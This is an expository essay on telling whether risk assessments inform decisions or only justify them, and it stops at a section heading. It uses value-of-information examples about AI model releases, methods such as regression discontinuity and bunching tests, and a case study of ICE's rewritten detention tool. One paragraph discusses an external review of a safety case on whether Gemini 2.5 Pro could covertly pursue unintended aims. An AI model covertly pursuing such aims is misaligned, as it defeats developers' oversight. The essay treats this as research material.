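# Model risk assessments that justify decisions rather than inform them

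## What it means for a risk assessment to inform a decision or to justify it

A risk assessment is any score, rating or report that estimates how likely or how bad a harm is. Many are risk scores, where a statistical or AI model assigns a number or category to a defendant, a loan applicant, a bank's trading position or a possible military target. A judge, lender or commander then decides what to do. Other assessments are of the models themselves, as when companies that build advanced AI systems test them for dangerous abilities before release. Some of these companies also publish risk reports, in which they make a case for how dangerous their models are.

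Organisations give the same reason for producing both: the assessment should help somebody choose. An assessment informs a decision if a different result would have led to a different decision. It justifies a decision if the choice would have been the same whatever the result, and someone cites the result to defend it. The difference is counterfactual, so a single case file will rarely reveal it. Suppose a lender turns down an applicant with a poor credit score. The score may have settled the matter, or the loan officer may have already decided against the applicant and found the score convenient. The letter of refusal would read the same. (Telling the two apart usually takes many cases, or an experiment.)

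The counterfactual test only works once someone has named the decision. *From More to Better* (2026), a paper on measurement and experiments in AI products, uses the example of evaluating a coding agent on one debugging task. The result can help developers fix a weakness in the agent without settling whether to launch it, which depends on how often users meet the weakness and how serious the consequences are. The result therefore informs an engineering decision, but a company that cited it as grounds for the launch might only be justifying the launch. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to specify which decisions depend on an evaluation before they build it.

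### What a result is worth

Decision theory has an exact measure of how much a result can matter. The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after seeing a result compared with deciding without it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines it as the gap between two ideal decision-makers, one who sees the signal and one who has to pick the best action without it. Written out:

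$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,\theta)\mid s]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,\theta)]$$

Here θ is the unknown fact, s is the result, a is the action and U is the payoff. The action can vary with the result in the first term but not in the second. If the same action is best under every result, the two terms are equal and the value is zero.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release an AI model that has a 0.1 probability of being harmful. Releasing a safe model gains 10, releasing a harmful one loses 60, and holding the model back yields 0. Before deciding, the company can run a test that catches 80% of harmful models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

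| Model | Test result | Probability | Payoff if released |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | No flag | 0.81 | 10 |
| Safe | Flag | 0.09 | 10 |
| Harmful | No flag | 0.02 | −60 |
| Harmful | Flag | 0.08 | −60 |

Without the test, the company should release the model, since the expected payoff is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3, compared with 0 for not releasing. With the test, it can choose to release only if there is no flag, which raises the expected payoff to 0.81 × 10 − 0.02 × 60 = 6.9. The test is worth the difference of 3.9, because acting on the flag avoids an expected loss of 4.8 from harmful models and gives up an expected gain of 0.9 from safe ones. If the company ignores the flag and releases anyway, its expected payoff is 3 minus the cost of the test.

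*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) proves a version of this for firms that keep evaluating an AI agent after putting it into service. If the firm cannot repair the agent, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, evaluation has no gross value however large the sample, and the firm loses what it spent on it. More generally, a finding is worth nothing exactly when the best repair is the same under every finding. That can happen for innocent reasons. For example, a firm that can fix every fault for free will fix them all, so it doesn't need to know which is worst. If it can fix only one of two faults, it gains the difference between them by knowing which is worse. These results are derived from a small model, which the paper does not estimate from its data, but the logic applies to release decisions with little change.

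The payoffs so far count everybody's losses. If the company instead bears a loss of only 5 when a harmful model gets out, and other people bear the remaining 55, the test no longer affects its decision. A flag raises the probability of harm from 10% to 47% (0.08 out of 0.17), but release still has a positive expected payoff for the company (0.53 × 10 − 0.47 × 5, or about 2.9). The company therefore releases the model whatever the test shows, and the test is worthless to it. Obeying the flag would lower the company's expected payoff by 0.5, from 8.5 to 8.0, but would prevent an expected loss of 4.4 for everyone else. The total gain would again be 3.9, so the test is as valuable to the public as before. With these numbers, the company's own loss would have to exceed 11.25 before a flag led it to withhold the model.

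Such a company might still pay for the test. The result is clean 83% of the time, and the company can then truthfully tell regulators and customers that the probability of harm is 2.4% rather than 10%. In those cases it behaves exactly like a company that would have obeyed a flag. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how safety measures could fail, warns about cases like the other 17%, in which the evaluation was accurate but other priorities overrode it.

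Someone can ignore a flag in good faith, though. In the example, a flag multiplies the odds of harm by eight. A person who sincerely put the initial probability of harm below about 2% would be right, given that belief, to release despite a flag, even counting the full loss of 60. The test has no value for that person either, but they could have said so before running it.

The simple counterfactual test is also incomplete, because a company can pass it even when its results say little about the facts, and a result matters only for what it reveals about them. Suppose the company's test is retuned to catch 20% of harmful models instead of 80%, and the company still obeys every flag. The value of the test drops from 3.9 to 0.3. If it catches only 10% of harmful models, the same rate at which it flags safe ones, obeying it yields 2.7, which is worse than having no test. The company could still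 truthfully say that a flag would have stopped the release. An assessment therefore informs a decision only if the result depends on the facts and the decision depends on the result. Rewriting a tool or adjusting its inputs weakens the link between the facts and the result, while selective citation, convenient thresholds and reports that nobody has to act on break the link between the result and the decision.

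### Why organisations collect results they do not use

Organisations often pay for results that cannot change a decision, although by the formula nobody should. Martha Feldman and James March tried to explain why in *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981). They wrote that people in organisations "ask for reports and do not read them" and "act first and receive requested information later". *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012), an essay on their paper, goes through the reasons they gave.

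Organisations gather more information than they use partly because of incentives. The people who gather information mostly don't use it themselves, so they may care more about volume than relevance. Decision-makers know that many of their choices will be criticised in hindsight, so they try to cover every outcome and gather more than they can use. Organisations also monitor things like sales and working hours, and most of what they record never changes anything. Like a smoke alarm that has never gone off, this monitoring still passes the counterfactual test, because somebody would act if the figures were bad enough.

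Feldman and March also described what happens when people use information to push for outcomes they already favour. Rivals do the same, the supply of information grows, and sensible readers learn to distrust all of it. Using risk assessments to justify decisions can therefore leave later assessments with less influence than they deserve. A manager who has read ten favourable reports from a team that always wanted to launch has some reason to skip the eleventh, even if it is honest.

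Their main explanation, however, was symbolic. Where people believe that good decisions rest on information, a thick file suggests a competent decision-maker and reassures superiors whether or not anybody used its contents, much as an audit can reassure people who never see its findings. This can happen without anybody lying. The theory is an interpretation of how organisations behave, and we can't use it to tell from the file alone whether a particular assessment was symbolic.

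Carol Weiss, who had worked extensively with the US government on its use of social research, described the same gap from the researchers' side. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, a summary of her 1979 paper, lists seven things that "using" research can mean. The use of research to inform a decision matches the problem-solving model, in which officials face a choice and research supplies knowledge they lack. Weiss thought this was rare, and wrote that most studies appear to "come and go without leaving any discernible mark". Using research this way requires a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, clear findings that arrive in time, and no strong political interests opposing them.

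Two of the models on Weiss's list describe research used to justify a decision. In the political model, officials have already taken a position and use research to support it. In the tactical model, the findings hardly matter. The agency benefits from having research under way, because it can point to a study to deflect criticism or ally itself with well-known researchers for the prestige. Weiss saw some value in political use, because research has a better chance of affecting the outcome when partisans back it, and she wanted the different sides to have access to it. An assessment that merely justifies a choice for the minister who made it may well inform a legislator who has yet to vote, so the counterfactual test must specify a person as well as a decision.

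Her enlightenment model is harder to fit in. In this model, research gradually changes how officials think about a problem, without any one finding changing a particular decision. Carrie Conaway, recommending an earlier article by Weiss on this subject, thinks such use is probably far more common than the direct kind. Managers who read a series of risk reports could likewise start to worry about a hazard they had never considered, even if no one report ever stopped a release. That would be real influence, but it is easy to claim and hard to check, so it is weak evidence that a given assessment affected a given choice.

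In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian of science Theodore Porter argued that calculation spread through public life where outsiders distrusted the experts, rather than because it had worked so well in the natural sciences. When the British Parliament wanted an objective procedure for determining whether an insurance company was sound, experienced actuaries testified that none existed and that soundness was a matter of judgement. *Book review* (2024), on the blog Surfing Complexity, presents the actuaries as professionals with enough standing to resist. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which planned dams and waterways, lacked that standing and had to show that the ratio of a project's benefits to its costs was above 1.0.

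Formally, the ratio informs the decision, since a project that falls below 1.0 fails. But people fought over how to count the benefits and classify the costs, and the figures shifted with the politics. *In Numbers We Trust*, Jerome Ravetz's 1997 review of Porter in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the struggle between the Corps and the rival Bureau of Reclamation during the New Deal. Each agency had cost-benefit analyses to match its own mandate, flood control for the Corps and irrigation for the Bureau, and competing farm interests manipulated the analyses. The decision may still have depended on the ratio, even though the ratio partly reflected who wanted the dam.

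In an interview with Adam Florin in *The Greatest Number*, Porter pointed out that impersonal rules stop officials from making selfish choices or giving special treatment. Welfare officers who could award benefits according to their own sense of need might favour people close to them, even without ill will, and people who seemed different would do worst. On this view, following a numerical rule protects officials from suspicion because the rule limits their choices, and they deserve that protection as long as the rule really does limit them.

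### Explanation, motivated reasoning and over-reliance

When the reasons for a decision are written down matters little to whether an assessment informed the decision or justified it. A judge who reaches a view in the morning and writes it up in the afternoon gives honest reasons if they are the ones that led to that view. A score that tipped a lender against a loan informed the decision even if nobody mentioned it until the applicant complained. An assessment is used to justify a decision only if no result could have changed the choice.

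Motivated reasoning is closer to justifying use. The decision-maker consults the result but wants a particular answer and weighs the evidence to favour it. In the worked example, a flag is eight times as likely from a harmful model as from a safe one. To release a flagged model while counting the full loss of 60, a manager would have to believe that the ratio was below 1.5. A manager who is keen to launch could reach that belief gradually by arguing that the testers had an old version, the prompts were unrealistic, and real users would never do that. Some of these points may even be correct. Unlike in justifying use, a strong enough result would still change the decision, although the two can be very hard to tell apart from outside.

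AI companies run this risk when they write their own safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The review identifies confirmation bias and conflicted incentives as hazards when developers write the argument themselves. The documents available for the review also did not make clear whether the safety case had played any part in the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only exploratory research. Whether a safety case is biased is a separate question from whether it affects the decision to release a model.

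Over-reliance is the opposite failure, because it gives a tool's result too much influence on the decision, while a result used only to justify the decision has none. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) measures the value of a signal to someone who uses it optimally, and contrasts this with people who overweight or underweight AI recommendations. In those terms, using a result only to justify a decision is the extreme case of underweighting, where the result gets zero weight.

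Even informative advice can make decisions worse. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) gives an example in which a person picks one of three actions, one of them a safe default, and can gather information with some effort. When a coarse two-valued AI signal becomes available, the person gathers less information on their own. The saved effort leaves them better off overall, but the payoff from their decisions falls from about 5.36 to 4.42, a loss of nearly 18%. The example is theoretical and uses chosen numbers, so it doesn't establish how often this happens, but it does show that passing the counterfactual test doesn't guarantee a good decision.

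The distinction matters in practice because the remedies are opposite. Someone who defers too much to a score needs more freedom to depart from it, while someone who cites scores only when convenient needs less. Asking them about a decision won't show which remedy is needed, because both will say they went by the score.

### When giving reasons misleads

Defending a decision with an assessment is legitimate. People affected by a decision are owed reasons, and a stated reason gives them something to contest, such as a wrong input or a threshold that makes no sense. Outsiders can also use the evidence. For example, the review of DeepMind's safety case was possible only because the company had published it. A result that did not change the decision may still be good evidence about the risk. A company could honestly write that it had decided to release on other grounds and that the test had also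 found no problems.

The citation misleads people who take it to mean that a bad result would have stopped the decision, when it would not have. In the worked example, 2.4% of released models are harmful if companies withhold every model the test flags, and 10% are if they run the same test but release everything. A regulator who knows only that companies test before release cannot tell which figure applies. If companies release everything and the regulator assumes the lower figure, it understates the risk about fourfold. Publishing each clean result helps the regulator assess the models that passed, but not those released despite a flag. In the example, 47% of those are harmful, and companies have a strong incentive to say little about them.

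## How to test whether an assessment affected the decision

Investigators can test whether an assessment affected a decision in five ways. They can change or withhold the result, compare cases on either side of a threshold, check whether results cluster on the threshold's favourable side, compare how often people reject a tool's advice in each direction, or check whether the commitment came before the result. Changing the result comes closest to the counterfactual in the definition. The other methods mostly use records that organisations already keep, but are easier to misread.

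### Change or withhold the output

In the simplest experiment, a coin toss determines whether the decision-maker sees the score for each case. The experimenter then compares the decisions made with and without the score. Since the two groups otherwise differ only by chance, any difference in decisions too large to be luck must come from the score.

Withholding a score measures the effect of having one at all, which can differ from the effect of a high score compared with a low one. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) gave 2,140 members of the public simulated bail and home-loan cases and showed a risk score to only some of them. Within each group, some people made decisions while others only estimated the risk, so Green and Chen could separate changes in people's estimates from changes in how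 heavily they weighed risk. The scores made the estimates more accurate, but they also made people more cautious about loans at every level of perceived risk, and this extra caution cut lending by 8.3%. Part of the effect apparently came from seeing a risk score, whatever its value.

To isolate the effect of the result itself, the experimenter has to change it. Deliberately giving an applicant a worse score than they deserve would be unethical, but Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, a study at a selective US university. They trained two similarly accurate models on slightly different years of past admissions. For each of 19,545 applications, they picked one model at random and showed admissions officers its score, from 1 to 10. Among the 14,305 applicants to whom the models gave different scores, showing the higher score raised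 the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), which could easily be due to chance. Admission rates still rose steadily with the displayed score, so anybody reading only the records would have concluded that officers relied on it. Presumably the scores matched the decisions mainly because the models had learned from past decisions what officers look for.

The scores may still have had an effect. Only about 4% of those applicants got in, and the data can't rule out an increase of 1 percentage point, which would be a quarter of that rate. When the two scores differed, they were about two points apart on average, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of replacing a 2 with a 9.

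A malfunction sometimes provides a rough version of this experiment. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-abuse hotline where some of the displayed scores were wrong. Staff changed their behaviour when the tool arrived, but they evidently used other information too, because they were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

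An average effect near zero can also hide effects that cancel out. If a score leads a judge to detain ten more high-risk defendants and release ten more low-risk ones, the detention rate doesn't change. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) found little overall effect on the judge's decisions in a randomised trial of a bail score. A result like that needs a breakdown by risk level before anyone concludes that the judge ignored the score.

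The experiment itself can change how people respond to scores. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) points out that a judge who sees scores in half of her cases may ignore them to stay consistent, but might follow them if she saw one in every case. She may also respond less if the tool flags more people than she can deal with, or if she has seen it make mistakes. One remedy is to vary the share of cases with scores from judge to judge, but this requires many judges.

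*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) measures whether a tool's influence improves decisions by comparing the accuracy of people alone, the AI alone, and people who have seen the AI's recommendation.

### Compare cases on either side of a threshold

A threshold is the score at which a rule calls for a different action. Suppose a hospital's software alerts staff when a patient's score reaches 65. A patient at 65.1 is barely sicker than one at 64.9, but only the first triggers an alert. If patients' treatment or outcomes change abruptly at 65, the alert probably caused the change. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

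Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, used it to study an alert of this kind at Stanford Hospital. Their analysis covered 963 patients within seven points of the threshold. At the threshold, the alert cut the chance of a cardiac arrest, a call to the emergency team or a move to intensive care by an estimated 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). They ran the same comparison on patients from before the alerts began, when clinicians couldn't see the scores, and found no significant jump. A jump in that earlier group would have meant that something other than the alert was changing at the threshold score of 65.

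These are outcomes for patients, so to learn whether a score affected decisions, an investigator should look for a jump in the decisions themselves, such as how often staff met to discuss the patient. The jump needn't be from 0% to 100%. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes "fuzzy" versions of the design for tools that inform decisions without determining them.

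The comparison only covers cases near the threshold, so a jump at 65 doesn't show how doctors treat patients who score 90. It can also miss a doctor who relies heavily on the score but reads it as a continuous scale, because that doctor's decisions might not jump at 65.

Repeated scoring creates a subtler problem, because an alert changes a patient's care, which can change their later scores. The Stanford software rescored patients every 15 minutes, and Gallo and colleagues used each patient's highest score. Hait (2026), in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, models this problem with two scorings. In one example, the alert lowers risk by four percentage points, but the comparison shows a one-point increase. Looking only at patients closer to the threshold doesn't help, but using the first score does, provided that early and late alerts work equally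 well. Hait did not reanalyse the Stanford data, in which Gallo and colleagues saw little delay between a patient first crossing the threshold and reaching their highest score.

### Look for bunching

Comparing cases just above and below the threshold also fails if somebody has been adjusting scores to move cases across it. This causes bunching, an excess of cases just on the favourable side. To detect it, an investigator sorts the cases into narrow score bands, uses the bands further from the threshold to estimate how many cases the nearest bands should hold, and compares those estimates with the actual counts.

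In an invented example, a lender approves loans that score 600 or more, and the overall pattern suggests that each band near 600 should hold about 10 loans. The band just above the cut-off holds 25 and the band just below it holds 2. If each of those 27 loans were equally likely to land in either band, the lower one would end up with two or fewer about three times in a million, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The upper band has 15 more loans than expected, but the lower band has only 8 fewer, so about 7 must have come from somewhere else. Loan officers may have raised some applicants' scores by more than one band, or brokers may have sent the lender extra applicants they knew would just qualify.

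A gap in scores below the 600 cut-off and a cluster above it don't prove cheating. Applicants who knew the cut-off may have paid off a credit card to reach it, which makes them safer borrowers. If the file leaves out refused applications, that would explain the gap but not the cluster. An investigator could check whether officers re-entered applicants' incomes shortly before approval, and whether loans with scores just above 600 default more often than those scores predict.

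Bunching is evidence that the threshold mattered, since people have little reason to nudge a score that has no consequences.

Someone may have made adjustments even when the counts are smooth. In Hait's model, shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in the counts while the people on the two sides of the threshold still differ. A lender that makes its whole model more lenient raises every score without creating a pile-up, so researchers who study bank ratings also compare the ratings that different banks give the same borrower.

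### Compare overrides in the two directions

An override is a human decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. Someone who follows a tool only when it matches their own view (selective adherence) will mostly override it in one direction. The investigator therefore counts overrides separately for each kind of recommendation, as *The Human Factor* does for US immigration officers.

In another invented example, a tool recommends detaining 100 people it labels high risk and releasing 100 it labels low risk. Officials follow 95 of the recommendations to detain but only 55 of the recommendations to release. They seem to want to detain people and to cite the tool when it recommends detention.

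But officials who believed every score could produce the same figures. Suppose they think that releasing someone who goes on to do harm is nine times as bad as detaining someone who would have been harmless. They should then detain anybody whose risk is above 10%, because at that point the two expected costs are equal (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). If the tool draws its line at 20%, the cases might break down like this:

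| Tool's estimate of risk | Recommendation | People | Detained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 10% | Release | 55 | 0 |
| 10% to 20% | Release | 45 | 45 |
| Above 20% | Detain | 100 | 95 |

These officials accept the tool's estimates and disagree only about where to draw the line. The five people they released might have been seriously ill, which the tool didn't take into account. If the estimate for one of the 45 had been 5% instead of 15%, they would have released that person, so the score strongly influences their decisions. A nine-to-one ratio may give far too little weight to liberty, but that is a dispute about values, and as Green and Chen point out, bail decisions have to balance liberty against risk.

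Officials who never looked at the score could also produce these figures. They read much the same files that the score is based on, so their decisions would tend to match it for obviously dangerous people, and they might be stricter about everyone else. Lopsided overrides alone therefore don't show whether the score influenced decisions, or how much.

In the table, every overridden release recommendation is for someone near the tool's line. If the officials had detained people with estimates of 2% as often as people with estimates of 19%, considering one kind of mistake worse than the other couldn't explain it. They must have had other information or wanted to detain those people anyway, and outcomes can help show which. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations, possibly because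 they were better at picking relevant signals from additional information. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with out-of-state addresses, although an address did little to predict misconduct.

### Compare the date of the commitment with the date of the result

The easiest test is to compare when the decision-maker became committed with when they first learned the result. If they learned it after committing irreversibly, it cannot have influenced the decision.

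The hard part is establishing when the decision-maker learned the findings and when they committed to the decision. They may hear the findings informally weeks before the date on the report. Formal approval may come long after the real commitment, such as a signed contract. An early announcement may also be conditional, as when a company schedules a launch for June but is prepared to cancel it if tests in May go badly.

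A useful measure of commitment is the cost of cancelling the release. In the earlier release example, releasing a model that the test has flagged has an expected payoff of about −23 (0.53 × 10 − 0.47 × 60). A company that counts everybody's losses should therefore cancel the release of a flagged model unless cancelling would cost it more than 23. Each contract and announcement adds to that cost, and once it exceeds 23, even this company will release the model whatever the test result.

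The dates of the assessment and the decision can rule out influence but can't establish it, since a manager who receives a report a month before the decision may never open it.

### When an assessor never blocks anything

When reviewers approve almost every proposal, their assessment may be a formality. But people may also fix or drop unsafe proposals before submitting them, or all the proposals may have been safe. The approval rate can be the same in all three cases, so distinguishing them requires other evidence.

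One way to detect an empty assessment is to submit something that ought to fail. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office invented a surgical gel, a company and a doctor, and sent a plan for human trials to three independent boards that review medical research (Kutz 2009, *Human Subjects Research*). Two boards raised serious objections, and a member of one called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board, run by the company Coast IRB, approved it unanimously.

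At the hearing that followed, a congressman said Coast's own records showed that it had approved 356 of 356 protocols in five years, with one dissent in 2,492 votes. Coast's chief executive disputed the figures (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit*, 2012). If the figures were right, it's hard to believe that every protocol was safe as submitted. If each had even a 2% chance of deserving rejection, the chance that none of the 356 did would be below one in a thousand. According to the subcommittee's chairman, one reviewer had also written that a lack of approval from the drug regulator would not affect his recommendation. Reviewers rarely state in writing that something would not change their recommendation. The investigators sent each board only one fake plan and chose boards with light paperwork, so their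 test is better evidence about Coast than about review boards in general.

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on government requests for secret surveillance, is a better candidate for a review that leads to changes before final submission. It approved over 99% of final applications, which led critics to call it a rubber stamp. Its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, responded in his *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* that 24.4% of matters over three months had changed substantively because of the court's questions or actions. The government also withheld some applications, often after learning that a judge would not approve them. Walton conceded that it could be a judgement call whether the court alone had caused a change. Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies* quotes Boasberg, another judge on the court, as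 saying the share was about 20%.

Official statistics can miss much of this. The 2024 report by the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts substantive changes to the government's proposed orders, but not changes the government made to its own applications, such as adding facts to show probable cause.

To tell whether an assessment led to repairs or changed nothing, an investigator needs the drafts, the list of withdrawn proposals and the reasons for each change. To check a claim that all the proposals were already safe, independent reviewers could reassess a sample of the original submissions without knowing the outcome, or follow up the approved ones to see whether they caused harm. Deterrence is harder to document because people may never draft what they know a reviewer would reject. The best evidence of it is how proposals change when the reviewer arrives or leaves.

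### Why a rigged tool can still change behaviour

In 2017, US immigration authorities changed their detention tool so that it never recommended release. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that this change cut releases from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. A recommendation can work as a default whether or not the tool is any good. An official who departs from it may have to explain why, and will probably be blamed if the person then does harm, while an official who follows it can cite the tool as the reason.

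An assessment used to justify a policy can still affect decisions in individual cases. If an agency's leaders have already decided to detain more people and rig a tool to recommend it, the tool's results justify their policy without having informed it. But those results may still affect whether an officer releases someone. An experiment that withheld the recommendation from some officers would find this effect, and an investigator who stopped there might conclude that the tool was informing decisions. To detect the rigging, the investigator also has to vary the facts, for example by giving the tool made-up cases that range from harmless to dangerous and checking whether its recommendation changes.

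## Rewriting the tool so that it gives the wanted answer: immigration detention

The tool that stopped recommending release in 2017, the Risk Classification Assessment, began as a reform. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports immigrants, piloted it in July 2012 and was using it nationwide by the end of January 2013. A government-commissioned study had found pervasive abuse in detention centres, and officials wanted ICE to detain people only if they were dangerous or likely to abscond. ICE's director promised Congress more transparent and uniform decisions. According to *The Human Factor*, the Obama administration expected its officers to be harsh and hoped the tool would nudge them towards leniency.

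Most of what outsiders know about the scoring comes from *Manipulating Risk*, by Evans and Koulish (2020). They requested the rules in 2014, and the Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE, replied that it had no such records. After they sued, the department released more than 1,700 pages.

### How points became a recommendation

An ICE officer first recorded any special vulnerability, such as pregnancy or serious illness, and the software checked whether the law required detention. For people ICE was free to release, the recommendation depended mainly on two scores.

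The public safety score came mostly from criminal records. A conviction in the last five years added 2 points for a low-severity crime, 4 for a moderate one, and 6 or 7 for the most severe. Most older convictions added fewer points. The flight score added points for warning signs, such as 2 for no stable address, and subtracted points for ties to the community. Cut-offs then turned each score into a low, medium or high risk level.

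The two levels together determined the recommendation. The tool could recommend release, detention with the option of bond (a payment that secures release), or detention without bond, or it could leave the choice to a supervisor. Supervisors made the final decision in every case, but had to give a reason if they departed from a recommendation. These were the rules for people with no special vulnerability or earlier removal order:

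| Public safety risk | Flight risk | 2012–2013 | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor decides | Release | Supervisor decides |
| Low | High | Bond | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium | Low | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | No bond |
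| Medium | High | Bond | Bond | No bond |
| High | Low | Bond | Bond | No bond |
| High | Medium | Bond | No bond | No bond |
| High | High | Bond | No bond | No bond |

A low flight-risk rating was hard to get at first. Someone who lived with close relatives (−1), had been at the same address for six months (−1) and had a child with US citizenship (−2) would score −4. The cut-off for low risk was −5, so without another point in their favour, such as for having a lawyer, they were rated medium risk even with no criminal record.

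The tool therefore hardly ever recommended release. According to Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention*, it did so in 0.6% of cases between July 2012 and December 2013, or about 1,500 times. The law required ICE to detain many of the others. But in early 2013, when the release rate was 0.8%, the tool recommended detention without bond for only 47% of people, nearly all of them presumably for legal reasons. It recommended release for only about 1.5% of the rest.

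Supervisors were stricter than the tool in some ways and more lenient in others. They detained 76% of people without bond, but they also released 10%, presumably mostly from the 20% of cases the tool had left to them.

### Fitting the score to the decisions

By February 2013, supervisors were overriding a quarter of the recommendations. The most common reason was that the tool conflicted with immigration procedure by recommending bond for people in expedited removal, a fast-track deportation process. ICE soon corrected this. The second reason was an arrest for drink- or drug-driving. Some local offices detained everybody with such an arrest, while others set a standard bond of $25,000.

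In January 2014, ICE changed the scoring. It told local offices in a memo that the changes would bring the tool closer to its priorities and to the decisions staff were already making, and it predicted fewer overrides. One change raised the severity of most drug possession offences from low to moderate. Another lowered the highest score that counted as a low public safety risk from 4 to 3. Someone with one recent possession conviction and strong family ties had previously scored 2, a low risk, and the tool recommended release. After the changes, the same person scored 4, a medium risk, and the tool left the decision to the supervisor, who could detain them without having to override a recommendation or explain why.

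Experienced officials may know things that a formula leaves out, so their disagreement can be a good reason to revise it. ICE would still have needed to find out whether the officials or the tool were right, for example by checking whether people rated low risk went on to commit crimes or abscond. Evans and Koulish asked for the evidence behind the scoring and its revisions, and received none. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) reports that ICE judged the tool by how often staff overrode it, a measure that would give a perfect score to a tool that copied every prejudice of its users.

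Some of the 2014 changes made the tool more lenient. ICE reduced the severity of petty theft, gave family ties more weight and extended the release recommendation to people with a medium flight risk and a low public safety risk. Disagreement with the tool also fell during a period when it wasn't edited. *The Human Factor* shows officers' rate of dissent falling from 30% to a little over 15% in about a year under a single version.

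### Turning enforcement priorities into risk

The February 2015 edit instead stemmed from the Obama administration's newly announced deportation priorities, which included people who had entered the country unlawfully since the start of 2014. ICE added 14 flight-risk points for people who had entered in that period. Community ties could now subtract at most 6 points, leaving 8, and a low flight risk required a score of 1 or less. At the same time, the tool stopped counting a history of absconding.

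ICE produced no evidence that the arrival date deserved 14 points. Recent arrivals might abscond more often because they have fewer ties, but the tool already scored ties separately. A government can have good reasons to deport recent arrivals first without those people being more likely to miss a hearing.

The scoring of drink-driving and domestic violence is further evidence that some of the points never measured danger. From the start, either offence added 7 points to the score used for the release decision, as many as murder. But in the score used to decide how secure a detainee's facility had to be, the same offences counted at their ordinary severity, which was initially low. If ICE had believed these people were as dangerous as murderers, it would presumably have wanted to hold them in equally secure facilities.

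The 2015 edit also removed the bond recommendation. In the New York area, Koulish and Evans count 559 people whom ICE detained with the option of bond in 2014, 45 in 2015 and one in 2016. Supervisors had the final say throughout. The new priorities came at about the same time as the edit, so the totals can't show how much of the drop was due to the software.

### Removing release

On 5 June 2017, under President Trump, ICE removed release from the tool's possible recommendations. The Department of Homeland Security said it wanted "to better align" ICE's processes with Trump's executive order on border security, as quoted in Government Executive. It cited no finding that the people the tool had recommended for release were dangerous. An ICE spokesman noted that staff could still overrule the tool, according to a complaint in Justia's *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration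 and Customs Enforcement*. ICE also said that the tool could still make recommendations about bond, as VICE's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* reports. That is hard to reconcile with ICE's own data. According to an analysis of that data, filed by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU 2020), the tool stopped recommending bond in about February 2015.

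Hausman found that the tool began recommending detention in more than nine cases out of ten, and that ICE also cut the tool's referrals to a supervisor by two-thirds. Press reports that the tool now always recommended detention were slightly exaggerated, because it could still make these referrals.

To measure the effect, Hausman compared decisions just before and just after 5 June. The mix of people ICE arrested was changing during 2017, but it is unlikely to have changed overnight. Releases, whether outright or on bond, fell from around 10% to around 5% of decisions. Officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, even though the tool was now making many more of them. Hausman also found that supervisors overruled officers' decisions to release people more often than before.

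The edit therefore restrained officers who would otherwise have released people. Before it, officers overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release, but almost none of its recommendations to detain. They could already detain someone whatever the tool recommended, but to release someone they had relied on a recommendation to release or a referral. The edit eliminated those recommendations and most referrals. Criminal court judges are freer to disagree with such tools, and in one setting that Hausman cites they overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain.

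ICE changed the flight-risk scoring on the same day, so Hausman could not separate the effect of that change from the effect of the missing release option. Some of the pressure on officers may also have come from managers. But the executive order was issued in January, so it alone doesn't explain a sudden drop in June. Unless ICE issued other instructions that day, the software change is the most likely cause.

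In New York, many officers were already overriding the tool's recommendations to release people before ICE changed it. Koulish and Evans found that the override rate for people with a low public safety risk rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May, then dropped quickly once the tool stopped recommending release. ICE had adopted the stricter officers' view and applied it to their colleagues as well, but anyone looking only at the override rate would have thought that officers and the tool were coming to agree.

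### The duty to assess each person

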